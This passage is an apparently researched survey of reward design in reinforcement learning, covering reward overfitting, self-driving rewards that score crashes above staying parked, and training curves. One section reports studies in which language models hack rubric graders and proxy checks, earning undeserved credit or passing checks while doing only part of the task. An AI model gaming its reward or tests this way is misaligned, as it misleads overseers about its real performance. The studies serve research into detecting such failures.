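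An appendix to the study gives a better measure, which reduces the effect of luck by comparing average scores across all three algorithms. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had discarded a reward that beat their final one by more than 20,000. For example, P28's final reward averaged 8,793, and a discarded one averaged 35,367. The 24 seem to include two people who tried only one reward and so had none to discard. Without them, the figure would be 50%. This measure still doesn't show that the final reward was better with the designer's own algorithm.

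Participants could hardly have run these checks themselves, because they had 55 minutes in total and training four rewards once with each of the three algorithms would have taken about 74 minutes on the researchers' computer. The low correlations are therefore stronger evidence of reward overfitting than the 68% figure is.

### How trial and error fits a reward to an algorithm

When an agent stops improving, the designer can change either the reward or the algorithm. Eleven of the surveyed practitioners had changed the algorithm or its settings, nearly as many as had changed the reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues report that all eight research teams who described their process had adjusted the reward until their algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. The designer keeps a reward change that raises the score, whether it describes the task better,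 compensates for a weakness in that particular algorithm, or coincides with a lucky training run.

Machine-learning students meet the same problem when they choose between models. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh warn them not to evaluate many alternatives on the test set, because the best score among many is partly due to luck. Reward designers also tend to repeat nearly the same test. Booth and colleagues suspect that someone who has tried a reward with one algorithm will next change the settings rather than the algorithm. Five successes on such similar tests are weaker evidence than they appear.

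The problem also arises outside the grid. In *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search*, Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues (2026) trained systems to improve delivery plans by choosing which kind of change to try next. In theory, the ideal reward was the reduction in the plan's cost. But repairing a broken constraint reduces the cost by orders of magnitude more than an ordinary improvement, and tuning DDQN with this reward produced a system that chose almost at random.

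They therefore tried the logarithm of the reduction. Three reductions of 10 earn 3 in total, while a single reduction of 100 earns only 2. This may mislead an algorithm that adds up rewards, but it can't mislead simpler "bandit" algorithms, which consider only the immediate reward of each choice. On the delivery problem, DDQN did worse with the logarithmic reward than any other method did. With a third reward, which also took computing time into account, it did about as well as most. The bandits did equally well or better with the logarithm. The researchers tuned the weights in the third reward, which may have helped DDQN, so this isn't a clean comparison of two fixed rewards. PPO was less sensitive to the choice of reward. Molinghen and colleagues attribute this to PPO using estimated returns only during training, whereas DDQN uses them to choose actions.

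Some weights within a reward can depend on the algorithm's settings much more than others. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, trained PPO on a simulated moon landing with many combinations of settings and reward weights. The best weight for distance from the landing pad changed greatly with the settings, but the best weight for tilting hardly changed. They recommend tuning rewards and settings together. For a simulated humanoid trained with PPO, this scored 5,433, against 4,826 for tuning the settings alone and 4,464 for tuning the reward alone. This tuning deliberately fits the reward to one algorithm, which is sensible if nobody will reuse the reward with another.

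Better algorithms may reduce the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a stronger learner solves several standard robot-arm tasks under almost any reasonable reward. The researchers used a modest set-up so that differences between rewards would stay visible.

### Writing the reward twice

Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two reward functions, a fixed one that defines the task and another that helps a particular algorithm learn. The designer treats the second as one of that algorithm's settings. On the grid, the first would be [0, 0, 1, 1], and the second could be any reward that leads to a high score on the first. Someone who switches from DDQN to A2C would redesign the second reward and compare the two algorithms on the first. For the comparison to be fair, both algorithms would need similar tuning effort.

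Separating the training reward from the task reward exposes an invalid training reward only if the designer can write the task reward and runs tests in situations where the training reward might fail. The specialists in the grid study could already see the task metric beside the return from their own reward, and more than half of them still submitted an invalid reward.

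## Reward functions in self-driving research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from published research on self-driving. Most of the functions they could score gave a higher return to a drive that ends in a crash than to a car that never leaves its parking space. Haste might explain the specialists' mistakes in the grid study, where they had one hour and a toy problem, but it is a poor explanation for mistakes in published research, where designers have months, co-authors and referees.

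### Nineteen publications, eight checks

Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. They included all 13 they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues and six from respected venues devoted to driving. The designers were therefore specialists, so the results are not direct evidence about newcomers.

The reviewers arbitrarily picked ten of the publications for close study and tried to record each one's reward function, discount factor, rules for ending a run and time step length. Only one of the ten described all of these thoroughly, so the reviewers wrote to the other nine papers' authors. Some details were still missing after that. For example, the first author of a paper on highway driving didn't know how much simulated time a step covered, so the reviewers assumed 30 steps a second.

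They then applied eight checks, treating a failure on any of the first five as a flaw in the reward and a failure on any of the last three as a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | Ranking a trip above one that people agree is better | 7 of 9 |
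| Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Encouraging bad behaviour that shows up in trained policies | 1 mild case |
| Missing attributes | Leaving out an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Counting one outcome twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward to improve learning | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | Leaving out details of the problem | 9 of 10 |

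The shaped rewards encouraged habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A mild loophole appeared in a racing game, where the reward favoured the middle of the track, so the car stayed there and missed the best racing line.

### A drive, a parked car and a crash

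The second check compares an imagined trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked, so that outcome should have the higher return. The third check adds a successful trip to calculate how high the risk of crashing can be before driving has a lower expected return than staying parked.

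Take the returns from the earlier driving example: 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. They are in the right order, so this reward passes the second check, even though a policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 and beats staying parked. At some higher crash rate, q, driving and parking come out equal:

10(1 − q) − 50q = 0, so q = 10/60 = 1/6

This reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues call this balance the indifference point. They express it as p, the probability of arriving safely:

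p = (return when parked − return for crashing) / (return for arriving − return for crashing)

Here p is 50/60, so there are five safe trips for every crash. The crashed trip covers half the route, so the car travels 5.5 route lengths per collision, or 5.5 km if the route is 1 km long.

The review estimates the same three returns for nine of the ten published rewards. It omits the tenth because collisions appeared to be impossible in that task. The estimates ignore discounting and rest on assumed speeds and route lengths (often 1 km).

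| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, with imitation of human drivers | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, matching an ideal speed and path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving, with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
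| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The crash figure in the last row follows from the published reward formula and matches the review's indifference point. The review itself prints a smaller penalty.)

Under seven of the nine rewards, the crash scores higher than the parked car. These seven have no indifference point, because driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash. In six of them, the crashed drive earns almost exactly half as much as the completed one, because the car collects its reward for half the route and loses almost nothing for the crash itself.

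The other two rewards have the right order but allow high crash rates. For the intersection, p is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, so the reward allows a crash on about one crossing in six. For the crowd, p is 0.962, which allows a crash on about one trip in 26. The trips are about 20 and 40 metres long, so these rates amount to one collision every 0.11 km and 1.02 km respectively.

For comparison, the reviewers estimated the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37. The estimate was roughly one collision per 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards requires driving that safe, and even the strictest would approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often.

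The comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are. Police reports miss minor collisions, and teenagers drive some of their kilometres on empty roads, whereas these two tasks cover only difficult stretches. Counting crashes per trip avoids the second problem, but a crash at one intersection in six would still be unacceptable for a human driver. The crowd result also depends on the score given to the parked car. The reviewers gave it 120 seconds of time penalties. If refusing the trip scored 0 instead, parking would beat even a perfect drive, which scores −31.

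Matching even the drunk teenager would take a far larger crash penalty than most people would think of writing, about −20,000 instead of −50 if each 1 km trip is worth 10. Penalties that large can fail when software clips rewards. In Knox's example, a collision scores −1,000,000 and arriving scores 1, but if every reward is clipped to between −1 and 1, the two have the same magnitude.

### How a sum hides the price of a crash

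The first row of the table comes from *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a driving simulator that many later researchers adopted. Its reward adds five weighted terms. The car gains 1 for every metre towards its goal and 0.05 for every km/h of added speed. It loses 2 for moving fully onto the pavement, 2 for moving fully into the opposite lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. The review describes damage as a number between 0 and 1, so wrecking the car cancels the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. Even if the scale ran to 50,000, a wreck would cancel the reward for only one metre.

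Other penalties are small compared with the total reward a car can earn by driving. The roundabout reward subtracts 10 for a collision, but the car can earn 5 on every step, so two more steps of a tenth of a second each offset the crash. One of the town rewards subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle, which a car travelling at 60 km/h recovers in less than 0.2 seconds. The specialists in the grid study made much the same mistake when they compared numbers within a single step instead of considering the total.

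Halving the length of a time step doubles the number of speed rewards a car collects per kilometre, while the crash penalty stays the same. If a publication omits the step length, readers cannot tell how severe a crash penalty of 10 is relative to the speed rewards.

Discounting would not fix these reward functions. One of the town-driving teams used a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps a second. Knox calculates that, with these settings, a reward 4.4 seconds ahead keeps only 1% of its value. A crash half a minute away would barely affect the estimated value of setting off.

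The rewards weighted collisions wrongly and left out other conditions altogether. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward should probably cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. They judged that all ten rewards lacked at least one. Time, collisions and progress appeared most often. A reward without a term for the passengers' experience does not penalise harsh acceleration and braking. However, the list includes wear and pollution, so it is hardly surprising that every reward missed something, and some omissions were deliberate. Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out traffic lights and speed limits, but they told readers that the car was free to ignore both.

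*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road, and did not include progress. Where other traffic reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move. The system learned to drive partly because its designers also trained it to imitate human drivers.

Even a complete list of attributes can fail when the designer adds them up. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that stops halfway through every trip with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both make the same average progress, yet the reviewers would much rather use the second. A sum also lets enough of one attribute offset any failure on another, whereas people may want the car both to arrive and to avoid crashing. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money as one remedy. The US Department of Transportation,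 for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

### Faults that tuning leaves in place

All eight teams that described their design process had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward function.

The same process is unlikely to reveal that a reward function scores a crash higher than staying parked. The designer watches a car that drives, sees it crash less as training goes on, and has no occasion to score a trip in which it stays parked. Published results don't help much either, because only three of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards reported the return. In the other five, a reader could not easily tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that hardly penalised them.

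*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks, but objects that checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical in a task as complex as driving. This objection is reasonable for the search for loopholes. It applies less to the comparison of three trips, which requires a few lines of arithmetic and a ranking that someone untrained in reinforcement learning could supply.

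### Prototypes in a simulator

These rewards came from research prototypes. Knox and colleagues say they do not mean to condemn the work, and that nobody should hold the racing game to real-world safety standards. Dosovitskiy and colleagues were demonstrating a simulator, and reinforcement learning was one of three methods they used. They stopped training after the equivalent of 12 days of driving because more would have taken too much computing time.

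A reward that fails the check can still train an acceptable policy, because a crash usually ends the run. Under the CARLA reward, a car that crashes halfway forfeits the roughly 500 points it would have earned on the rest of the route. Arriving safely is still the best policy if the car can learn it, so the reward is not necessarily invalid. The small penalty for a crash matters when every available policy carries some risk, which is true on real roads but may not be in a narrow simulator. The reward then determines whether the car should drive at all and how much safety it should give up for speed.

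Designers also have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An agent that has just begun training crashes constantly, and it may learn to stay still if the penalty is heavy. The reviewers answer that designers could start from a competent policy or gradually raise the penalty to its proper value, but they leave it to later research to show that these methods work.

Later work by Jaeger and colleagues supports both sides. They retrained Roach, a popular system whose reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading. It sometimes learned to wait at green lights. A stationary car at a red light earns the full reward for speed, and lights in the simulator are mostly red, so the car could wait through a short green phase and keep collecting reward. One of the ten rewards in the earlier review introduced this general design, which became standard for leading systems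 in CARLA.

Their own reward, CaRL, gives the car one point for each percent of the route it completes. A collision ends the run, and lesser offences such as speeding multiply the reward by a factor below 1. The table shows driving scores out of 100 for both rewards, at two settings for how much data the algorithm uses per update.

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
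| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Each reward performs better in one setting, as expected from the overfitting experiments on the grid. The best scores, 34 and 38, are close given the variation between training runs. CaRL's main advantage is that it allowed much larger updates. With 30 times as much data, it scored 64, compared with 73 for a hand-written rule-based driver.

Yet CaRL fails the parked-car check too. A collision ends the run but subtracts only 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway scores 49, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small on purpose, so that early in training the car isn't punished for starting to drive. The resulting policy had far fewer collisions than the other reinforcement-learning systems they tested. This is good evidence that failing the check need not ruin a policy in simulation, though they have not yet shown that the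 policy transfers to real cars.

Some recent designers deliberately penalize crashes too lightly. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), each simulated car draws a random collision weight between 0 and 1, so that the roads contain both careful and reckless drivers. A car that draws 0.1 loses 0.2 for a crash at 10 metres per second, less than the 0.25 it gets for reaching its next waypoint. The policy receives the weight as an input, so the designer can change it after training but still has to decide how heavily to penalize crashes. Jaeger and colleagues point out that an earlier system of this kind needed such weights tuned after training to produce a good driver.

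## Judging a reward by its early training curve

A designer who works by trial and error must decide after every change whether the new reward is better than the old one. The quickest evidence is the training curve, which plots score against training time. Full training takes minutes on a small grid but days for a language model, so designers have good reason to decide early. In Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 specialists, 12 had judged their latest reward partly by watching the agent midway through training, and 6 had plotted the return from the reward they were still changing.

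No study appears to have measured how much designers trust an early training curve. Booth and colleagues discuss themes in how the 30 specialists in the grid study chose rewards, but not when they stopped a training run or what they concluded from its curve. In the abstract of a later doctoral thesis, Booth reports the faulty rewards and their dependence on the algorithm, but no finding about curves.

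How much participants trusted early training curves can only be inferred from the time they had. With the network-based algorithms, one training run of the length the researchers used took 3 to 11 minutes, so someone who did nothing else for 55 minutes could have completed 5 to 18 runs. Participants tried about four rewards each, which leaves roughly one to four full curves per reward, and the notebook let them stop a run early. They probably often chose between rewards after seeing a single curve for each, but they may have done so because time was short, not because they trusted the curves.

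### Differences between identical runs

Two training runs with the same reward can produce different curves, because the network starts from random values and the system explores at random. Researchers measure this variation by changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes such a test on a language model, with the same data, settings and number of steps in each run. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the error usually quoted, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. The researchers had previously reported differences between training recipes that were too small to distinguish from this variation. Reinforcement learning has a further source of variation, because the system's random actions determine the data it learns from. Booth and colleagues cite a 2018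 paper on this problem.

Suppose reward A scores one standard deviation higher on average than reward B, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a single training's score and the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a designer who trains once with each reward will prefer B 24% of the time. With three trainings each, which few people in the grid study had time for, the error rate falls to 11%, and with ten each it falls to about 1%.

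The grid task added more randomness because the notebook moved the food and water for every new agent. By the earlier count of round trips, a good policy avoids hunger on about 107 of the 200 steps when the food and water are three steps apart, but on only about 45 when they are nine steps apart. A participant could improve a reward and still see the score fall by half because the new placement was harder.

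### Curves of the designer's own reward

A curve may also plot the wrong quantity. The figures below illustrate this with participant P23's reward from the grid study, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], when the food is nine steps from the water. They are approximate totals for a 200-step run.

| Behaviour | Return under P23's reward | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty throughout | −10 | 0 |
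| Round trips between water and food | just under 80 | 45 |
| Staying at the water | 100 | 0 |

If an agent learned these behaviours in order, its return would rise steadily even as it went from eating regularly to never eating. Participants could have noticed this from the task metric, but a designer without a computable metric would see only the rising return.

Returns from successive versions of a reward are also hard to compare. If a designer multiplies every reward by 100, as P20 roughly did, the same behaviour produces a curve 100 times as high. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly warns that the gap between a training score and a true one changes with the units of the training score, and recommends reporting the two scores separately.

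Knox advises designers who keep the task reward separate from any shaping to plot both returns over training. They could then see whether a shaping term is pulling the policy away from the task.

### Two curves in rubric training

The most detailed comparison of a training score with an independent one comes from research on language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, and another language model, the grader, decided whether the answer met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The rubrics came from a software-generated collection, so the experiment didn't test how well people write them.

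The researchers trained two models in each of the two subjects, one with a weak grader and one with a strong grader, and kept all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of three more capable models used the same rubrics to grade answers to 300 held-out questions. Its scores did not affect training. The researchers also tested the medical models every 50 steps on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. All scores below are out of 1.

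| Training step | Panel score, weak grader | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

In all four trainings, the training score was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before it. With the weak grader, it therefore gave no sign that the HealthBench score had peaked at step 200 or that the panel score had stopped improving around step 250. By step 450, the HealthBench score had lost about a fifth of its gain. (The study's text puts the loss at a quarter, but its own scores give 19%.)

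Even an independent curve would have helped little early in training, because the two medical models had almost identical HealthBench scores at step 50. The model trained with the weak grader fell behind only later.

Checking the graders before training would also have shown only a modest difference between them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders' judgements with those of medical experts on answers from older models, using an agreement score out of 100 that gives passes and failures equal weight. The weak grader scored 76.3, the strong grader 80.2 and the panel 80.5. A grader's errors on ordinary answers may matter little until training starts to favour the answers that trigger them.

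The researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training grader since the previous checkpoint were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak grader was already giving a lot of undeserved credit at the first checkpoint, while the panel score was still climbing. Part of the later increase may have occurred because real improvement slowed, leaving mistaken credits as a larger share of new ones.

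The losses were fairly small. At step 450 the weak grader's medical model was still well above its starting point on both independent measures, so its training curve correctly showed improvement but was misleading about how much the model had gained and when to stop. The researchers trained only once per configuration, so some of the decline may be noise. When they repeated the weak-grader medical training with larger models, the share of undeserved new credits again rose by about 25 percentage points, but the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had its highest panel score at the final checkpoint.

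An independent grader can also miss a problem if it uses the same rubric as the training grader. In the medical training with the strong grader, the training and panel scores rose together, and none of the curves in the table would have revealed a problem. The panel models preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they compared answers by rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they compared them without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise, and the answers had nearly tripled in length.

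### How late the decline can begin

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a reason why problems may appear late in training. Early on, answers that score well usually are better. Further training pushes the model towards unusual answers, which the grader scores less reliably because its own training included few like them.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found larger declines than Mahmoud and colleagues did. They used the same weak grader to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also graded the model's answers to questions from outside the training set. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so they could not use it for every training answer. They argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge would shift its whole score curve up or down, but couldn't make it fall while the weak grader's curve rose.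 They acknowledge that a bias that changed as the answers changed could do this. The two studies are not fully independent, because they used the same grader and rubric collection, and both had researchers employed by Scale AI.

The same pattern appears outside rubric training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) compares the share of a model's solutions that passed the training check with the share that passed a more reliable one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes an agent whose reward favoured behaviour that looked diligent. The collapse recurred after its developers doubled the maximum length, and they concluded that the reward was at fault.

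| Training | Best independent score reported | Later independent score | Training score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Guo and colleagues, medicine | 31% at step 240 | 28% at step 600 | 72% |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues, science | 68% near step 200 | 46% at step 600 | Above its level at the peak |
| *Proxy Reward Internalization* | 49% near step 100 | 12% | 86% |
| *What Broke & Why* | 27% around step 500 | 20% around step 1,000 | 0.50 |

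In the third case, sustained exploitation began only around step 164, about 60 steps after the true pass rate peaked. In between, the model produced more solutions that passed the training check but did only part of the task. A designer who looked at step 100 would have seen real progress and no sustained cheating.

There is also no standard point in training after which a reward is safe. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave graders known biases and found that models began to exploit them at very different points, depending on the type of bias. The researchers located each point with numerical thresholds because they considered judgements of noisy curves by eye impossible to reproduce. Some flaws also produce no divergence at all. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a model may exploit a flaw from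 the beginning, or raise its training score while its true performance stays level.

A test with a small model may not predict what a more capable one will do. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the capability of agents in four environments with faulty rewards. More capable agents often earned higher training rewards but lower true rewards. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply. A designer who tested only below the threshold would have had no warning.

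The recent rubric experiments don't show a simple effect of model size, though. On science tasks in the study by Yang, Guo and colleagues, the stronger judge's scores fell from their peak by an average of 16 points for the smallest model, 22 for the middle one and 17 for the largest. The models had only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't rule out a threshold at larger sizes.

### Sound rewards that start slowly

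Designers can also mistakenly drop a good reward because its curve stays flat at first. Many rewards have the same best policy but differ in how quickly a system learns from them. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) reports that in simple tasks with Q-learning, penalising every step led to faster learning than rewarding the goal.

For the robot that has to reach its charger, a reward of −1 for every step and a discounted reward of 1 for arriving both make the shortest route best. If the algorithm's estimates all start at zero, the step penalty soon makes each action the robot tries look worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it keeps trying new ones. With the goal reward, every estimate stays at zero until the robot first reaches the charger by chance.

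The wait for a first success can be long, and it can vary widely between trainings. If random behaviour succeeds in one run out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance of no success in the first 1,000 runs and a 5% chance of none in the first 3,000. Two trainings with the same sound reward could therefore start to improve thousands of runs apart. A designer who stopped both after 1,000 runs might keep the reward after one training and discard it after the other.

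Booth and colleagues note that Sowerby's tests mostly used one algorithm with fixed settings, so a reward that led to fast learning in those tests may lead to slow learning with another algorithm or other settings. In their own grid experiments, a valid reward could do poorly at one discount factor and well at another. Someone who saw only the poor result would probably have blamed the reward. Several specialists in the study abandoned rewards that later scored far better than the ones they submitted, but Booth and colleagues don't report whether a slow early curve was the reason.

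## Designers with no training in reinforcement learning

No study appears to have repeated the food-and-water experiment with people who have never studied reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from students who wrote shaping rewards, interface researchers who adjusted a ready-made reward, and members of the public who rewarded a simulated dog or robot by hand. They all had fewer decisions to make than the specialists, because other people had already defined the task, chosen the reward's terms or built the algorithm that learned from their rewards.

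### Students who could program

In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018), Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues asked 48 computer-science students and three experts to help a program learn faster. The researchers call the students non-experts, but all could program and were specialising in AI. Sixteen had attended about two lectures on reinforcement learning, and the other 32 had taken an advanced AI course. The students may not have been far behind the undergraduates in the grid study. Rosenfeld and colleagues left research on people who cannot program to later work.

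The group of 32 split evenly between two games. In Pursuit, two predators chase a prey across a 20×20 grid. In Mario, based on the Nintendo game, the player heads right, collects coins and avoids enemies and gaps. The researchers supplied the program and the task reward, which in Pursuit was 1 for catching the prey, so the students didn't have to define success. In one 45-minute session, each student wrote a shaping reward to add to the task reward. In two other sessions, they instead wrote an abstraction, which treats groups of situations as the same, and a similarity function, which applies part of what the program learns in one situation to similar ones.

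The table shows how many of the students' aids helped. An aid helped if the program scored better with it than without it, either on average during training or at the end.

| Aid | Pursuit (16 students) | Mario (16 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward | 15 | 5 |
| Similarity function | 14 | 3 |
| Abstraction | 11 | 6 |

The other 16 students worked on robot soccer, but the researchers gave them a potential-based shaping reward instead of asking them to write one. Twelve of their similarity functions raised the average score during training, but only three of their abstractions did.

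In Pursuit, nearly everyone had the same idea. Fourteen of the 16 students encouraged the predators to move towards the prey and discouraged every other move. The discouragement is important, because without it the predators could have collected the bonus by going in circles, like the simulated bicycle. With a student's shaping reward, the predators took 45 steps on average to catch the prey during training, compared with 144 without one. (These averages seem to leave out the failures, which the researchers describe as 4 to 120 times worse than the unaided program.)

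In Mario, 11 of the 16 shaping rewards failed to help. A player who only moves right runs into enemies and falls into gaps, so the obvious reward, for moving right, is not enough. The students rated the task's clarity 9.5 out of 10, so they probably knew what the player should do and had trouble turning it into numbers.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that 45 minutes was too short, and the Mario expert's experience partly supports them. He spent two and a half hours on a similarity function for the game and then about two hours on a shaping reward, which did speed up learning. However, he reported that his best reward was the first or second he tried, and that the rewards got worse as he spent more time on them. His best reward was a simple one that favored moving right over moving left and keeping away from enemies and obstacles. The extra hours may have helped him mainly by making him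 familiar with the game's code.

The Pursuit expert also found that his first reward was the best of about a dozen. It gave the predators plus or minus 10⁻²² for each move. A bonus that small can break ties between moves whose values the program hasn't learned yet, but a billion billion of them would add only 0.0001 to the return, so they can hardly outweigh the reward of 1 for catching the prey. The researchers don't report how large the students' bonuses were.

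All three experts' shaping rewards helped, but one expert per task is too few to measure the effect of training in reinforcement learning. The experts also had no time limit, and their programs played a different number of games from the students' programs. In Mario, the expert's program played 200,000 games and the students' programs played 7,500.

The researchers measured scores after limited training and didn't check whether each shaping reward left the best policy unchanged. A program trained with a reward that changed the best policy could still outscore an unaided program that had much left to learn. The Pursuit result therefore shows that newcomers can speed up learning when the right direction is obvious, but it provides little evidence about whether they can write a valid reward from scratch.

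The students were poor judges of which aids worked. In Mario, they rated similarity functions the most suitable aid, at 8.3 out of 10, and shaping rewards the least suitable, at 4.7, although fewer similarity functions than shaping rewards helped. Programs with similarity functions were ahead of the unaided program for the first 400 games and then fell behind. The students saw a plot of the scores during each test, so some may have based their ratings on this early lead.

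### Sliders on a ready-made reward

*MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that produced mostly opinions as evidence. The paper's tool simulates a human arm with 26 muscles, so a designer can test a button's position without recruiting people to press it. Twelve researchers and practitioners in human-computer interaction took part in the workshop, and eight described themselves as novices in reinforcement learning. After a 20-minute tutorial that included reward design, the participants had 15 minutes to set up a task and start training.

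The tool's reward has four terms: the distance from the fingertip to the targets, a bonus for each target, a bonus for finishing, and a penalty for muscular effort. Users set each term's weight with a slider, and the tool displays the formula and each term's lowest and highest possible values. Users can't add terms, which rules out many mistakes. The arm also earns each target's bonus only the first time it reaches that target, so it can't keep collecting the same bonus the way the racing boat did with its green blocks.

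Participants rated the ease of defining a task 3.6 out of 5 on average, and the ease of training 3.8. These averages combine the eight novices with the four other participants. Eight of the twelve were satisfied with the behaviour the arm learned. Three suggested changing the reward weights next time, for instance to make the movement faster or less jittery. The tool plots success rates and reward terms during training, and one participant wanted "way less metrics" and better explanations of them.

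Nobody measured whether the reward matched what the participants wanted. Their satisfaction is some evidence that it did, since they had chosen the task and watched videos of the result. But they spent only about five minutes on plots and videos of a single policy, and a video shows only the situations that arise in it. In the grid study, a faulty reward could look fine until the food appeared in the opposite corner. Participants could also start from a saved example and change two task settings, so some may never have changed the reward weights. Bhattarai and colleagues warn that badly balanced weights can produce unintended behaviour.

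Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, measured how closely a language model's judgments matched those of the person who had explained to it what they wanted. They asked 21 people, more than half of them unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, what "respectful" behaviour would mean for a simulated apple picker who shares a field with others. Each person explained this in a conversation with the model, which then judged new runs on that person's behalf. The model scored 68% if the conversation had prompted people to reflect on their reasons and 59% if it hadn't, where guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people described how a self-driving car should act in moral dilemmas, and the corresponding scores were 65% and 53%.

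Even the better version's output often didn't match the judgment of the person who had instructed it. Some of the mismatch may come from the language model, GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time. But several people changed their idea of respect when they saw an example that didn't fit it, so they had no complete set of requirements to write down at the start. The researchers didn't train an agent on any of these rewards, so nobody knows what behaviour the rewards would have produced.

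### When praise adds up to a loop

People can also supply rewards without writing a rule, by watching a learner and pressing a key when it does well or badly. This takes no programming and seems natural to anyone who has trained a dog. The usual mistake is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of steps that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward.

Suppose a dog has to walk four steps along a path to its house, where the run ends. Its owner gives it a reward of 1 for every step towards the house and nothing for a step back. The dog can walk straight home or go one step forward and one step back forever. The returns at a discount factor of 0.9 are as follows.

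| Owner's rewards | Walking straight home | Walking back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step forward, 0 for each step back | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 for each step forward, −1 for each step back | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 for entering the house, 0 for everything else | 0.7 | 0 |

Under the first rule, a dog that maximises its return never goes home. A time limit wouldn't necessarily help. If the dog has ten steps, it can step back three times and still arrive home on the last step, earning a total of 7 instead of 4 before discounting.

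The owner could keep the praise but would have to offer a much bigger reward at the house. From the last tile before the house, stepping back and forth forever is worth 4.7, so the reward for going in has to be greater than that. At a discount factor of 0.99, it has to be more than about 50.

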